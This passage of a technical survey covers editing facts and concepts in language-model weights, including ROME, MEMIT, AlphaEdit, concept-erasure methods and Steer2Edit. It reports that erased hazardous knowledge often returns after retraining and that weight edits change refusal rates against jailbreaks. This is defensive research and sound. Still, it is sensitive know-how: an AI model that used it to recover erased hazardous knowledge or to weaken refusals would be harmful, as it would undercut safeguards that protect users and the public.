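Steering can make a model answer "Sacramento" in one conversation, but correcting a fact permanently requires editing the weights. Since 2021, researchers have tried to do this by finding the part of the MLP layers that stores a fact and rewriting it. This work is the longest-running test of whether knowing where a model stores something helps to change it. The edits work well on the sentences they target, but finding the fact first has helped very little. Edited models also do much worse in ordinary use than on the usual benchmarks.

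### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), Dai and colleagues looked for the neurons behind individual facts in BERT, a model that fills in blanks. They used integrated gradients, described earlier, to estimate how much each neuron's activation raised the probability of the correct answer relative to an activation of zero. For each fact, they kept the neurons, usually two to five, that scored highly across several wordings. Suppressing these neurons weakened the model's preference for the correct answer, and amplifying them strengthened it. But weakening a preference often doesn't reverse it, and in later tests the method seldom changed the model's answer.

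### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, searched for layers instead of neurons. Their method, causal tracing, runs a model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model answers "Seattle" and the experimenter records every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", so the model usually gets the answer wrong.
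3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the experimenter puts back the clean activations at one place in the network.

The tracing effect is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the noise cut the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the MLP outputs at the last token of the subject's name, in ten layers around layer 17, raised it to 15.0%. Restoring attention outputs at the same token added at most 1.6 percentage points. Restoring a single MLP layer made almost no difference, so tracing points to a range of layers rather than to one.

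Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLP layers read the subject's name and write the subject's properties to the residual stream. Attention layers then copy the relevant property to the position where the model answers.

### The rank-one update

To test this idea, they developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes the output matrix W of one MLP layer. The columns of W are the neurons' write vectors, so the layer's output is Wa, where a is the list of its activations. ROME treats W as a memory in which each key is a whole pattern of activations and each value is the resulting output, whereas in Geva and colleagues' account every neuron has its own key and value.

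To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME needs a key and a new value:

- The key, a\*, is the layer's average activations at the last token of "Space Needle", over 50 short random openings that end in the name.
- The value, y\*, comes from an optimiser. It searches for a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the layer's output at that token. A penalty on the KL divergence keeps the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a" close to the original.

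The new matrix W′ has to turn a\* into y\* while changing the output for other text as little as possible. If D is the change W′ − W, and r is the gap y\* − Wa\*, the problem is

minimise the sum of ‖Da‖² over ordinary text, subject to Da\* = r

Meng and colleagues minimise the error on the old keys and values, which comes to the same thing if W already fits them as well as it can. They assume that it does. Now let C be the sum of aaᵀ over ordinary text, which records how strongly neurons are active, alone and together. Setting the derivative to zero, with a vector Λ of Lagrange multipliers for the constraint, gives

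DC = Λa\*ᵀ, and therefore D = Λ(C⁻¹a\*)ᵀ

Since Da\* must equal r, Λ is r / (a\*ᵀC⁻¹a\*). The solution is

W′ = W + ruᵀ, where u = C⁻¹a\* / (a\*ᵀC⁻¹a\*)

Neuron *i*'s write vector changes from vᵢ to vᵢ + uᵢr. For any other activations a, the MLP's output changes by (u · a)r, so the edit has little effect on text for which u · a is close to zero.

For example, take a layer with two neurons. Ordinary text activates neuron 1 strongly and neuron 2 rarely, so C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If a\* is (1, 1), then u is about (0.01, 0.99), and nearly all of the change goes into the rarely used neuron. Text that activates only neuron 1 gets 1% of the change, compared with 50% without C. But text that activates only neuron 2 gets 99%, so the edit can still spill over to a subject that shares the rare neuron.

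Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset of false facts to insert. The table gives results for GPT-2 XL. The first two columns show how often the new answer became more likely than the old one, on the edited sentence and on paraphrases. The last column shows how often the correct answer remained more likely for similar subjects.

| Method | Edited sentence | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
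|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME was the only method in the table whose edits carried over to paraphrases and left answers about similar subjects mostly unchanged. The test is lenient, though, because the new answer only has to be more probable than the old one, even if the model would write something else.

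### Many facts at once

MEMIT, from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), extends ROME to thousands of facts. It finds a target change for each fact, then shares the changes out over several layers. In practice these are layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, according to *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024). *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) gives the update for each layer, which in the notation above is

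D = RA\*ᵀ(C + A\*A\*ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of A\* are the keys for the new facts, and the columns of R are the differences between the layer's desired and current outputs for those keys.

ROME requires the layer to produce the new value exactly. MEMIT balances errors on the new facts against changes to the layer's outputs on ordinary text. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that this balancing allows one formula to handle a whole batch of facts. For one fact and one layer, the formula gives ROME's update multiplied by q / (1 + q), where q is a\*ᵀC⁻¹a\*. In the two-neuron example, q is 1.01, so the layer would make only about half of the requested change.

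### Whether tracing finds the best layer to edit

ROME's developers chose which layer to edit from average tracing results. If tracing shows where a particular fact is, edits to that fact should work best in the layers with the largest tracing effects. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knows. They applied ROME to each fact at nine different layers, one at a time, and measured success as

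rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new answer. They then compared each score with the tracing effect for the same fact and layer.

At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

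These percentages partly reflect ROME's high average score, which was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last. That left little variation among the other layers for tracing to explain. But they also tried three other editing methods and four other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. Much of the variation was still unexplained, but tracing accounted for at most another 3.2 percentage points.

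They suggest, but did not test, that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. Suppose layers 16 to 20 together write 5 units towards "Seattle" at the subject's last token. If an edit makes layer 6 write 12 units towards "Paris", the edit outweighs the later layers. ROME's optimiser helps because it finds y\* by running the rest of the model, so y\* already accounts for what later layers will add. The last layer is an exception because no attention layer follows it to carry the change from the subject to the position where the model answers.

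Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact. If so, there is little reason to expect tracing to pick out the best one. Tracing can also point to different layers for the same fact. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt.

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, asked whether the edited layer needs to vary between facts. They edited every fact at every layer and compared each fact's best layer with the best single layer for the whole dataset. The single layer usually did nearly as well. One of the larger gaps was on the WikiBio dataset in GPT-2 XL, where accuracy on the edited prompts was 89.0% with each fact's own best layer and 82.6% with the best single layer. Causal tracing chose a layer that gave 68.9%. A rule that needs less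 compute, which picks the layer where the gradients for the old and new answers have the largest dot product, gave 74.8%. Tracing still beat a random choice of layer.

Results from other kinds of model are mixed. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that edits worked better in places with larger tracing effects. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that the correlation between tracing effects and editing success across layers was 0.98 in one model but 0.33 in another. These comparisons average over many facts, so they support using tracing to find a promising region of a network, but not to find the best layer for a particular fact.

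### Facts or word patterns

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, argue that the editing methods act on word patterns rather than knowledge. When they applied the knowledge-neuron search to grammar in BERT, it found one neuron for the singular "this" and "that" and another for the plural "these" and "those". These neurons were in the same upper layers as the neurons for facts, and the search singled them out about as clearly. Suppressing the plural neuron made words like "several" less likely, but also "scattered", which often precedes a plural noun without requiring one. Editing such neurons reversed the model's choice between a grammatical and an ungrammatical word in at most 5.2% of cases.

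ROME edits also failed to carry over to closely related statements. After an edit changed Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL still wrote, in sentences that began with the city, that Rome is the capital of Italy and Ottawa is the capital of Canada. After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a "toothache" but a dentist for "tooth pain".

The rank-one formula helps explain both failures. An edit changes the MLP's output on other text by (u · a)r, which is small unless the text produces activations similar to the edited key. "Canada" and "Rome" are different keys, and "toothache" and "tooth pain" may well be too. Meng and colleagues had already noted that reversing a statement takes a separate edit. The failures show that changing one key does not give a model everything we would expect from someone who had learned the fact. The model's original knowledge may not have the same gaps, because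 training could have stored the fact under many keys.

Niu and colleagues accept the evidence that tracing is a poor guide to editing, but they reject Hase and colleagues' conclusion that understanding a model's mechanisms may not always help to change its behaviour. They argue that the understanding was too narrow because it covered only the MLP layers, and they expect that studying whole circuits, including attention, will lead to better control.

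### Editable weights and interpretable components

A successful ROME edit shows that MLP weights are editable, but it gives little evidence about whether they are interpretable. An optimiser finds y\* by checking the model's outputs, not by looking up a neuron or feature labelled "Paris", and the edit works whether or not anyone can say what the vector means. The update also adds a multiple of r to the write vector of every neuron with nonzero uᵢ, so the new fact may not be stored in any small group of neurons.

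The knowledge-neuron method does depend on particular neurons, but in the CounterFact comparison it performed barely better than no edit. A researcher could test whether named components help by building y\* from them, for example by subtracting a transcoder's "Seattle" vector from the layer's output and adding its "Paris" vector. The researcher could then insert this value with the rank-one formula and compare the result with an ordinary ROME edit, which would show how much the labels contribute.

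### Edited models in ordinary use

Papers on editing have often reported success rates of about 96%. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured a success rate of 38.5%. They used six methods to correct Llama-2-7B's wrong answers, one edit at a time, and let the model answer normally.

Much of the difference comes from teacher forcing, in which the tester supplies the correct answer so far and checks whether the model predicts the next token. Suppose the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and the edited model would begin with "Marie". The tester counts one mistake, supplies "Wilhelm" anyway, and can then give credit for "Conrad" and "Röntgen". The usual tests also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer, which hides what comes next. In one case, that was the same name over and over. With ROME on Llama-3-8B, 95.4% of answers were right when cut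 to the correct length, but only 47.8% were right when the output ran until the model ended it.

The 38.5% average understates ROME's performance because it includes a method that scored 1.2%. ROME scored 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%, but FT-M, a fine-tuning method, scored 61.1%, so the more elaborate edits had no advantage on this model. On Llama-3-8B, ROME scored 69.1% and FT-M 56.0%. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that existing methods still often do well under teacher forcing but degrade substantially when the model generates its own text.

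Edited models also often fail to apply the consequences of a new fact. If an edit changes the university a person attended from Trinity College to Harvard, the model's answer about the city where that person studied should change too. Benchmarks measure this as portability. In tests by Datta and colleagues on three models, edits succeeded on the original question at least 95% of the time, but portability was only 48% to 60%.

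### Thousands of edits and AlphaEdit

Each edit slightly changes the output for other text, and these changes add up. ROME's formula also doesn't protect earlier edits, because C comes from ordinary text. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) made edits to GPT-J one after another and found that the damage to facts about similar subjects grew steadily. Yang and colleagues found that after 1,000 successive edits with ROME or MEMIT, models answered at most 0.2% of the edited questions correctly. With FT-M, three models answered 40.5% correctly on average, but they lost much of their other knowledge and scored between 0.4% and 20.4% on unrelated questions.

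*AlphaEdit* (2024) tries to prevent this by restricting the directions in which an edit can change W. It collects the activations a₀ for a large sample of knowledge to protect, then finds the directions in which these activations have almost no component. A matrix P keeps only those directions, and the method applies DP instead of D. Since Pa₀ is practically zero, so is DPa₀, and the layer's output for the protected sample stays the same however large the edit is. AlphaEdit also penalises changes to the outputs for earlier edits. In the two-neuron example, if the protected text activates only neuron 1, AlphaEdit leaves that neuron's write vector untouched, whereas ROME would give it 1% of the change. However, AlphaEdit then cannot edit a subject that activates only neuron 1.

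In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) repeated the original tests with the published code and extended them from 3,000 edits to 10,000. The table shows how often the models gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one on CounterFact and, in the last two columns, how often they still gave the correct answer the higher probability for similar subjects.

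| Model | No edits | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits | Similar subjects, no edits | Similar subjects, 2,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 22.1% | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% | 78.1% | 66.1% |
| GPT-J | 15.7% | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% | 83.4% | 75.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 7.8% | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% | 89.5% | 69.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.2% | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% | 87.1% | 66.5% |

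With AlphaEdit, the new facts were still in place after 2,000 edits, twice the number that had ruined ROME and MEMIT in Yang and colleagues' stricter test. But answers about similar subjects had already got worse, because the mathematical guarantee covers only the sampled activations. After 5,000 edits, all four models scored close to 50%, the result of guessing randomly between the two answers. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that the unused directions run out. They can't say whether GPT-J's recovery at 10,000 edits is real or a fault in the evaluation.

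General abilities also declined. Llama-3-8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 over 10,000 edits, and its ability to tell unsafe requests from harmless ones dropped sharply after about 5,000. The method also failed on Gemma-2-2B, possibly because that model rescales each MLP layer's output before adding it to the residual stream. Even at 2,000 edits, the edited models wrote incoherent text. Suresh and Hariharan could not establish whether the edits or the published code was responsible.

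Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *HiEdit*, also report that with existing methods, Llama-3-8B starts to lose both general knowledge and earlier edits after about 5,000 edits. They train one auxiliary network to choose the layers for each fact and another to turn the fact's gradients into weight changes. HiEdit improved on RLEdit, a strong earlier method, by 8.48% on average while changing only half the layers. Choosing layers separately for each fact is a form of localisation, but the first network learns which layers to choose from how well the edits work, not from where the model retrieves the fact.

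## Erasing concepts and adjusting behaviour in MLP weights

Methods like ROME and MEMIT change individual facts and leave the rest of what a model knows about a subject in place. An engineer who wants a children's chatbot to know nothing about guns would have to list and edit every fact about them. Barez and colleagues distinguish knowledge editing from concept erasure, which aims to remove a whole topic. Interpretable features seem better suited to erasure, because one feature can represent a topic that involves hundreds of facts.

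The main method of this kind, PISCES, stops models from answering most questions about a topic, and retraining restores less of that knowledge than it does after most other methods. But the edited models can still often pick the right answer from a list. For broader behaviours, such as refusing harmful requests, the most useful edits with a related method were mostly outside the MLP layers.

### How PISCES edits a neuron

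Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, took SAEs trained on MLP outputs and applied them to the vectors vᵢ that the neurons write. They could do this because an MLP layer's output is a weighted sum of those vectors. If e is the encoder vector of one SAE feature, then

e · (a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ) = a₁(e · v₁) + … + aₙ(e · vₙ)

The left side is the feature's value for the whole output, before the SAE applies its bias and nonlinear function. The right side divides that value among the neurons, so e · vᵢ is how much neuron *i* contributes to the feature per unit of activation. A single write vector may look quite unlike the outputs the SAE was trained on, so the SAE may describe it less accurately than a typical output.

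Once the researchers have chosen the features that represent a concept, PISCES does the following for each one:

1. It computes the score mᵢ = e · vᵢ for every neuron in the layer and finds the highest score, M.
2. It selects the neurons whose score is at least τM, where τ is a threshold between 0 and 1.
3. It changes each selected neuron's score to −μM, where μ sets the strength of the edit, and keeps the neuron's scores on unrelated features.
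4. It uses the SAE's decoder to turn the scores back into a vector, which replaces vᵢ in the model.

Suppose three neurons score 10, 6 and 1 on a Harry Potter feature, with τ = 0.5 and μ = 4. PISCES selects the first two and changes both scores to −40. The third keeps its original write vector.

Setting the scores to zero would remove the feature from these neurons. A score of −40 makes them write strongly in the opposite direction, and the researchers tried values of μ from 4 to 50. PISCES therefore partly works by suppressing a concept, and some of the edited models' answers look like suppression. Asked about the psychoactive compound in cannabis, the edited Gemma wrote about "cannibal" instead. Asked for another term for legal gambling, it discussed "legal grabbing". In both cases the model seems to have replaced the word with one that looks similar.

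A gated neuron can have negative activations, which reverse whatever it writes, so the edit must have the right sign. The researchers run text about the concept through the model and check whether each neuron's activation is usually positive or negative. They reverse the edit for the usually negative neurons, because it would otherwise promote the concept.

The SAE rebuilds each vector imperfectly, even where no feature has changed. If every neuron with any trace of the concept were edited, these errors would add up over thousands of neurons and damage unrelated knowledge and fluency. The threshold τ limits this damage by leaving most neurons unchanged. Another remedy would be to add to the original vector only the difference between the decoder's outputs for the new and old scores, as in the patching recipe described earlier.

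### Choosing the features

PISCES chooses features by the tokens that their decoder vectors promote or suppress, not by the texts that activate them. For each concept, the researchers pick two to five characteristic words, such as "Greek", "Greece" and "Athens" for Greek culture. A program adds spelling variants and tokens with similar embeddings, then finds features whose most promoted or most suppressed tokens overlap with the list.

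A person then reviews the candidates, usually in less than a minute, and discards those that mix the concept with others. For Greek culture, the researchers kept a feature that promotes "Greek" in several languages and rejected one that also promotes "Italians", "Spaniards" and "Egyptians". Finally, they drop any feature whose removal clearly lowers the model's score on general-knowledge questions.

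To erase one concept from Gemma-2-2B, PISCES needs about a fifth as much computation as the two fine-tuning methods it was compared with, excluding SAE training. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) observes that PISCES moves part of the work from repeated optimisation to finding and checking features.

### Tests against other erasure methods

Gur-Arieh and colleagues erased 11 concepts, including Harry Potter, golf, guns and uranium, from the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They compared PISCES with MEMIT, AlphaEdit and two fine-tuning methods:

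- RMU trains the model so that its activations on texts about the concept point in a random direction, while its activations on other texts stay the same.
- ELM trains a LoRA that makes the model's predictions about the concept resemble those for a harmless alternative.

For each method and concept, the researchers tried 100 combinations of settings and chose the best one using separate validation questions. The table gives each score as a percentage of the original model's, and lower is better in the columns for the erased concept. "Related topics" covers questions on neighbouring subjects, such as *The Lord of the Rings* for Harry Potter, and "Coherence" measures whether the model follows everyday instructions and writes fluently.

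| Model and method | Erased concept | Related topics | General knowledge (MMLU) | Coherence | Erased concept after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 49.5 | 52.1 |
| Gemma, AlphaEdit | 24.5 | 40.1 | 57.0 | 76.1 | 79.5 |
| Gemma, ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 99.3 | 85.4 |
| Gemma, RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 99.4 | 79.4 |
| Gemma, PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 98.8 | 51.5 |
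| Llama, MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 | 88.5 | 100.8 |
| Llama, AlphaEdit | 73.6 | 77.2 | 80.7 | 80.9 | 102.3 |
| Llama, ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 98.0 | 103.1 |
| Llama, RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 93.2 |
| Llama, PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 99.3 | 65.4 |

PISCES is only slightly better than the next-best method at erasing the concept itself, by 0.7 points on Gemma and 0.6 on Llama, well within the margins of error of 3 to 4 points. On related topics, it beats ELM by 30 points on Gemma, but it beats RMU by only 7 points on Gemma and less than 1 on Llama. MEMIT and AlphaEdit do poorly on most measures, which isn't surprising for methods designed to edit separate facts.

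The large gain from PISCES is in resistance to retraining (last column). On Llama, retraining restored 65.4% of the original accuracy after PISCES and at least 93.2% after every other method. On Gemma, PISCES and MEMIT were about equal on this measure, but MEMIT had also destroyed most of the model's knowledge of related topics.

### Recovery after retraining

The retraining test comes from Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* An erased model may give wrong answers because the information is gone from its weights, or because it is still there but harder to reach. To tell these apart, Deeb and Roger took a set of facts unrelated to one another and split it into two parts. They erased both parts, retrained the model on one, and tested it on the other. The second part can't be guessed from the first, so if the model could answer questions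 about it again, the information must still have been in the weights. Retraining recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy for all three methods they tested, including RMU. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that even training on unrelated data could restore almost all of the original accuracy.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues used a looser version, retraining on articles about the erased concept after filtering out sentences that seemed to answer any test question. A model could still infer some answers from the remaining text, so the recovery figures may be somewhat too high for every method.

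Even so, most of the knowledge about these topics seems to survive PISCES in Llama. Accuracy rose from 7.7% to 65.4% of its original level without further exposure to the answers. PISCES makes knowledge harder to recover than fine-tuning does, but an engineer who releases the weights publicly cannot assume the knowledge is gone.

### When the SAE has no clean feature

Results varied widely between concepts. On Gemma, PISCES reduced accuracy to 2.7% of its original level for Ancient Rome and 3.8% for golf, but only to 36.8% for uranium and 40.0% for pornography. For uranium, the researchers found features for the broader idea of "nuclear" but none specific to uranium. They rated whether each feature represented the target concept, and concepts with better-matching features had lower accuracy after erasure (a correlation of −0.72 across the 11 concepts).

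Editing more features tended to make the model lose more general knowledge, probably because reconstruction error accumulated. Erasing the concept of guns required editing 17 features, and the model kept only 84.9% of its general knowledge and 64.5% of its knowledge of related topics.

However, clean features did not guarantee lasting erasure. The golf and gambling features both received top ratings for clarity and for matching the concept, but retraining restored accuracy to 76.9% for golf and 26.6% for gambling. A feature may be effective for controlling the model's output about golf without containing most of the model's knowledge of the game.

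The manual filter is another weak point, because a feature's label can be misleading. *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with an automatic comparison that selects residual-stream features more active on dangerous texts than on harmless ones from the same field. In Gemma, this selected a feature labelled as being about flowers that was also active on texts about viral replication, and one labelled as being about financial crises that was also active on texts about poisoning and terrorism. A person relying on the labels would probably have rejected both.

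CRISP trains a LoRA instead of editing neurons directly. The LoRA learns to keep the selected features inactive on dangerous texts while preserving the model's activations on harmless ones. On questions about hazardous biology, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 68.3% to 30.9% (guessing would give 25%). Its accuracy on ordinary biology fell only from 76.8% to 74.1%, compared with 67.8% after RMU.

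### Multiple-choice questions

Gur-Arieh and colleagues measured erasure with open-ended questions. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026), a later paper from members of the same group, also tested PISCES with multiple-choice questions, using eight of the original concepts and four options per question. Before editing, Gemma answered 74.2% of these questions correctly and Llama answered 86.2%.

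With settings chosen for open questions, PISCES reduced accuracy on those questions from 62.0% to 14.0% on Gemma and from 74.5% to 11.0% on Llama. But the edited models still answered 66.8% and 76.0% of multiple-choice questions correctly, keeping about five-sixths of their original advantage over guessing. With settings chosen for multiple-choice questions instead, accuracy on these fell to 60.5% and 51.5%, and the models became worse at following instructions and writing fluently. RMU reduced multiple-choice accuracy much further, to 43.2% on Gemma and 25.2% on Llama.

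These results are consistent with PISCES mainly suppressing words. An edit that lowers the score of "Lucius" can stop a model from naming Draco Malfoy's father, but the model may still choose the right answer to a multiple-choice question, where it only has to write the letter next to the name.

PISCES's small lead on open questions also disappeared in the new tests. When both methods were tuned for these questions, RMU left 5.8% and 3.5% of answers correct, fewer than PISCES did. PISCES still preserved more knowledge of related topics.

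### Knowledge in the token embeddings

Suslik and colleagues think erasure fails partly because the methods edit only the MLP layers. A model also stores information in its token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the start of the computation. Their method, EMBER, splits the embeddings into features, finds those that belong mainly to the concept's tokens, and subtracts them. For each concept, it changes the embeddings of fewer than 0.14% of the tokens in the vocabulary.

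They tested EMBER alone and in combination with methods that act on the MLP layers. One of these uses the SNMF neuron groups described earlier. If f is a group's write direction, scaled to length one, the edit changes each neuron in the group to

new vᵢ = vᵢ − δ(vᵢ · f)f

With δ = 1, the neuron no longer writes along f, and a larger δ makes it write in the opposite direction. The method also edits the neurons' read vectors. Editing only the read vectors tended to erase more than editing only the write vectors, although it would leave the stored values in place. Unlike PISCES, this method subtracts one direction from each vector and keeps the rest, so it adds no reconstruction error.

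The table gives multiple-choice accuracy on the erased concepts, averaged over five concepts and five random seeds. Lower is better, and guessing would give 25%.

| Method | Gemma, after erasure | Gemma, after retraining | Llama, after erasure | Llama, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER alone | 52.1 | 57.4 | 40.8 | 52.6 |
| SNMF | 48.1 | 54.1 | 45.0 | 54.2 |
| SNMF with EMBER | 40.1 | 47.0 | 31.9 | 40.8 |
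| CRISP | 39.4 | 62.6 | 32.6 | 74.2 |
| CRISP with EMBER | 26.9 | 47.5 | 26.1 | 50.2 |
| RMU | 44.8 | 58.9 | 23.0 | 67.9 |
| RMU with EMBER | 31.8 | 51.8 | 22.7 | 44.8 |

The direct edits again resisted retraining better than fine-tuning did. On Llama, retraining raised accuracy by 9 points after the SNMF edit and by 45 after RMU. SNMF had erased less to begin with, but accuracy after retraining was still lower than with RMU. However, over all 18 concepts in the study, SNMF damaged general knowledge more than RMU or CRISP did on both models.

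EMBER alone did about as well as SNMF, although it changed no MLP weights. This could mean that the embeddings store much of the knowledge or, more simply, that the model still contains the knowledge but can no longer recognise the relevant names. After the SNMF and EMBER edits for Harry Potter, Gemma answered a question about who Hermione is with a request for more context, as if the name were missing. Suslik and colleagues acknowledge that edits to English tokens would not block access to the concept through another language. Asking the same questions in French would help separate the two explanations.

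### Turning a steering vector into weight edits

Engineers also want to change how a model behaves across all topics, for example by making it refuse harmful requests more reliably. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses difference-in-means vectors for such a behaviour to decide which attention heads and MLP neurons to edit. It computes one vector for each layer's attention output and another for its MLP output.

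Each component receives a rank-one change:

ΔW = λ s kᵀ

Here s is the steering vector scaled to length one, so the edit changes what the component writes only along that direction. The vector k determines which inputs trigger the change, and matches the inputs for which the component already writes most strongly along s. The number λ depends on g, the cosine similarity between s and the component's average output:

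λ = sign(g) × max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α))

The settings ρ and α limit the total size of the edits and the number of components edited. For example, with ρ = 0.5 and α = 0.4, a component with a similarity of 0.3 gets a λ of 0.33, and any component with a similarity below 0.2 stays unchanged.

The rule becomes simpler for an MLP neuron, which has a single number as its input. If āᵢ is the neuron's average activation, working through the signs gives

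new vᵢ = vᵢ + sign(āᵢ) × |λ| × s

Every selected neuron therefore contributes more to the desired behaviour on average, whether it originally supported or opposed it. The method needs no labels or SAE features because the steering vector specifies the target behaviour.

On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Steer2Edit raised the refusal rate against two jailbreak attacks from 49.9% to 88.2%, while average accuracy on maths, programming and common-sense questions fell from 35.5% to 28.0%. Ordinary steering did worse on both measures. It refused only 60.5% of the attacks when it wrongly refused harmless requests at a similar rate to Steer2Edit, about 66%. With Steer2Edit, Llama-3-8B preferred the truthful answer 53.1% of the time, up from 40.3%, and its average accuracy on other tasks fell by three points.

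Sun and colleagues also used Steer2Edit to shorten the reasoning that models write before they answer. On a set of maths problems, the edited Qwen3-4B-Thinking used about 4,100 tokens instead of 6,675 and still got 92.2% right. Accuracy fell more on harder questions. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the edited model scored 44.4%, compared with 67.5% for a variant of the method that left the reasoning longer.

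### Attention heads and MLP neurons

Sun and colleagues found that the best edits for safety and truthfulness were mostly in a small number of attention heads, while the best edits for shortening reasoning were spread over many MLP neurons in many layers. When they edited one kind of component at a time, attention edits achieved most of the gains in safety and truthfulness, and MLP edits achieved most of the reduction in reasoning length. MLP edits had so little effect on truthfulness in Gemma-2-2B that the researchers left those edits out.

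An engineer who can edit only MLP weights could therefore expect this method to shorten a model's reasoning but to affect refusals much less. But the method may understate what MLP neurons can do. For safety on Llama-2, the settings tried excluded any neuron whose similarity to the steering vector was below about 0.25, and few neurons are likely to match one direction that closely. For reasoning length in Qwen3, the cutoff was between about 0.03 and 0.16. The researchers chose these ranges because they worked well, but a lower cutoff means editing more neurons. The similarity score also doesn't capture indirect effects, such as a neuron that makes a later attention head trigger a refusal.

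One comparison in the paper suggests that MLP layers can affect refusals more than the results of the edits indicate. A rival method selected 100 units in the MLP layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat and multiplied their activations by six. This raised the refusal rate from 49.9% to 77.2% and lowered average accuracy to 30.2%, slightly above the 28.0% with Steer2Edit. Although this was steering, an engineer could make the same change permanent by rescaling the weights.

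Sun and colleagues also adapted AlphaEdit to refusals by editing a single MLP layer, but the refusal rate barely changed, from 49.9% to 50.3%. That test is weak evidence about MLP layers as a whole, because it covered only one layer and AlphaEdit limits what an edit can change. A better test would be to choose neurons throughout the network by how much they affect the refusal rate, then edit only their weights.

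## Editing after decomposing the weights themselves

PISCES rebuilds neurons' write vectors from SAE features, so the SAE's errors end up in the model's weights. Some researchers avoid this by splitting the weight matrices themselves into parts. If the parts add up to the original matrix, subtracting or replacing one directly edits the model.

So far, researchers have used weight decomposition to weaken GPT-2 small's recall of facts and to change one behavior of an even smaller model. A LoRA trained on enough examples changed the same behavior with fewer side effects. A newer method finds interpretable parts in larger models, but it doesn't require the parts to sum to the original weights.

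### Rank-one subcomponents

Any matrix W is a sum of simple pieces, each of which has one direction that it reads and one that it writes:

W = w₁r₁ᵀ + w₂r₂ᵀ + … + w_C r_Cᵀ

Given an input x, each rank-one subcomponent *c* of a weight matrix computes the dot product r_c · x and outputs w_c multiplied by the result. ROME inserts a fact by adding a new rank-one subcomponent to a matrix, whereas parameter decomposition looks for subcomponents that formed during training.

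One way to split an MLP layer's output matrix is by neuron, so that each piece reads a single activation aᵢ and writes vᵢ. A learned subcomponent can read a pattern across many neurons, so it might isolate a concept that the layer spreads over several of them. The direct-effect formula still applies, with w_c as the write vector.

The effect of editing a piece of the input matrix is harder to predict, because the pieces' contributions to each neuron are added together before the nonlinear function is applied. Suppose a ReLU neuron's input is the sum of 2 from one piece and −3 from another. Removing the first piece leaves the neuron's output at 0, while removing the second raises it to 2.

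Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that stand-ins such as transcoders are hard to relate to the model's own weights. A transcoder has a different structure from the original layer, so it can learn computations that the layer could not carry out. By contrast, any combination of weight pieces is a set of weights that the original architecture can run.

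Many different sets of pieces add up to W, so the sum alone can't identify the right ones. For any matrix A, W = A + (W − A), even if A has nothing to do with how the model works. Researchers therefore need a further test, and most use ablation. They look for pieces such that, on any given input, all but a few can be removed and the model still works normally.

### Facts about two athletes

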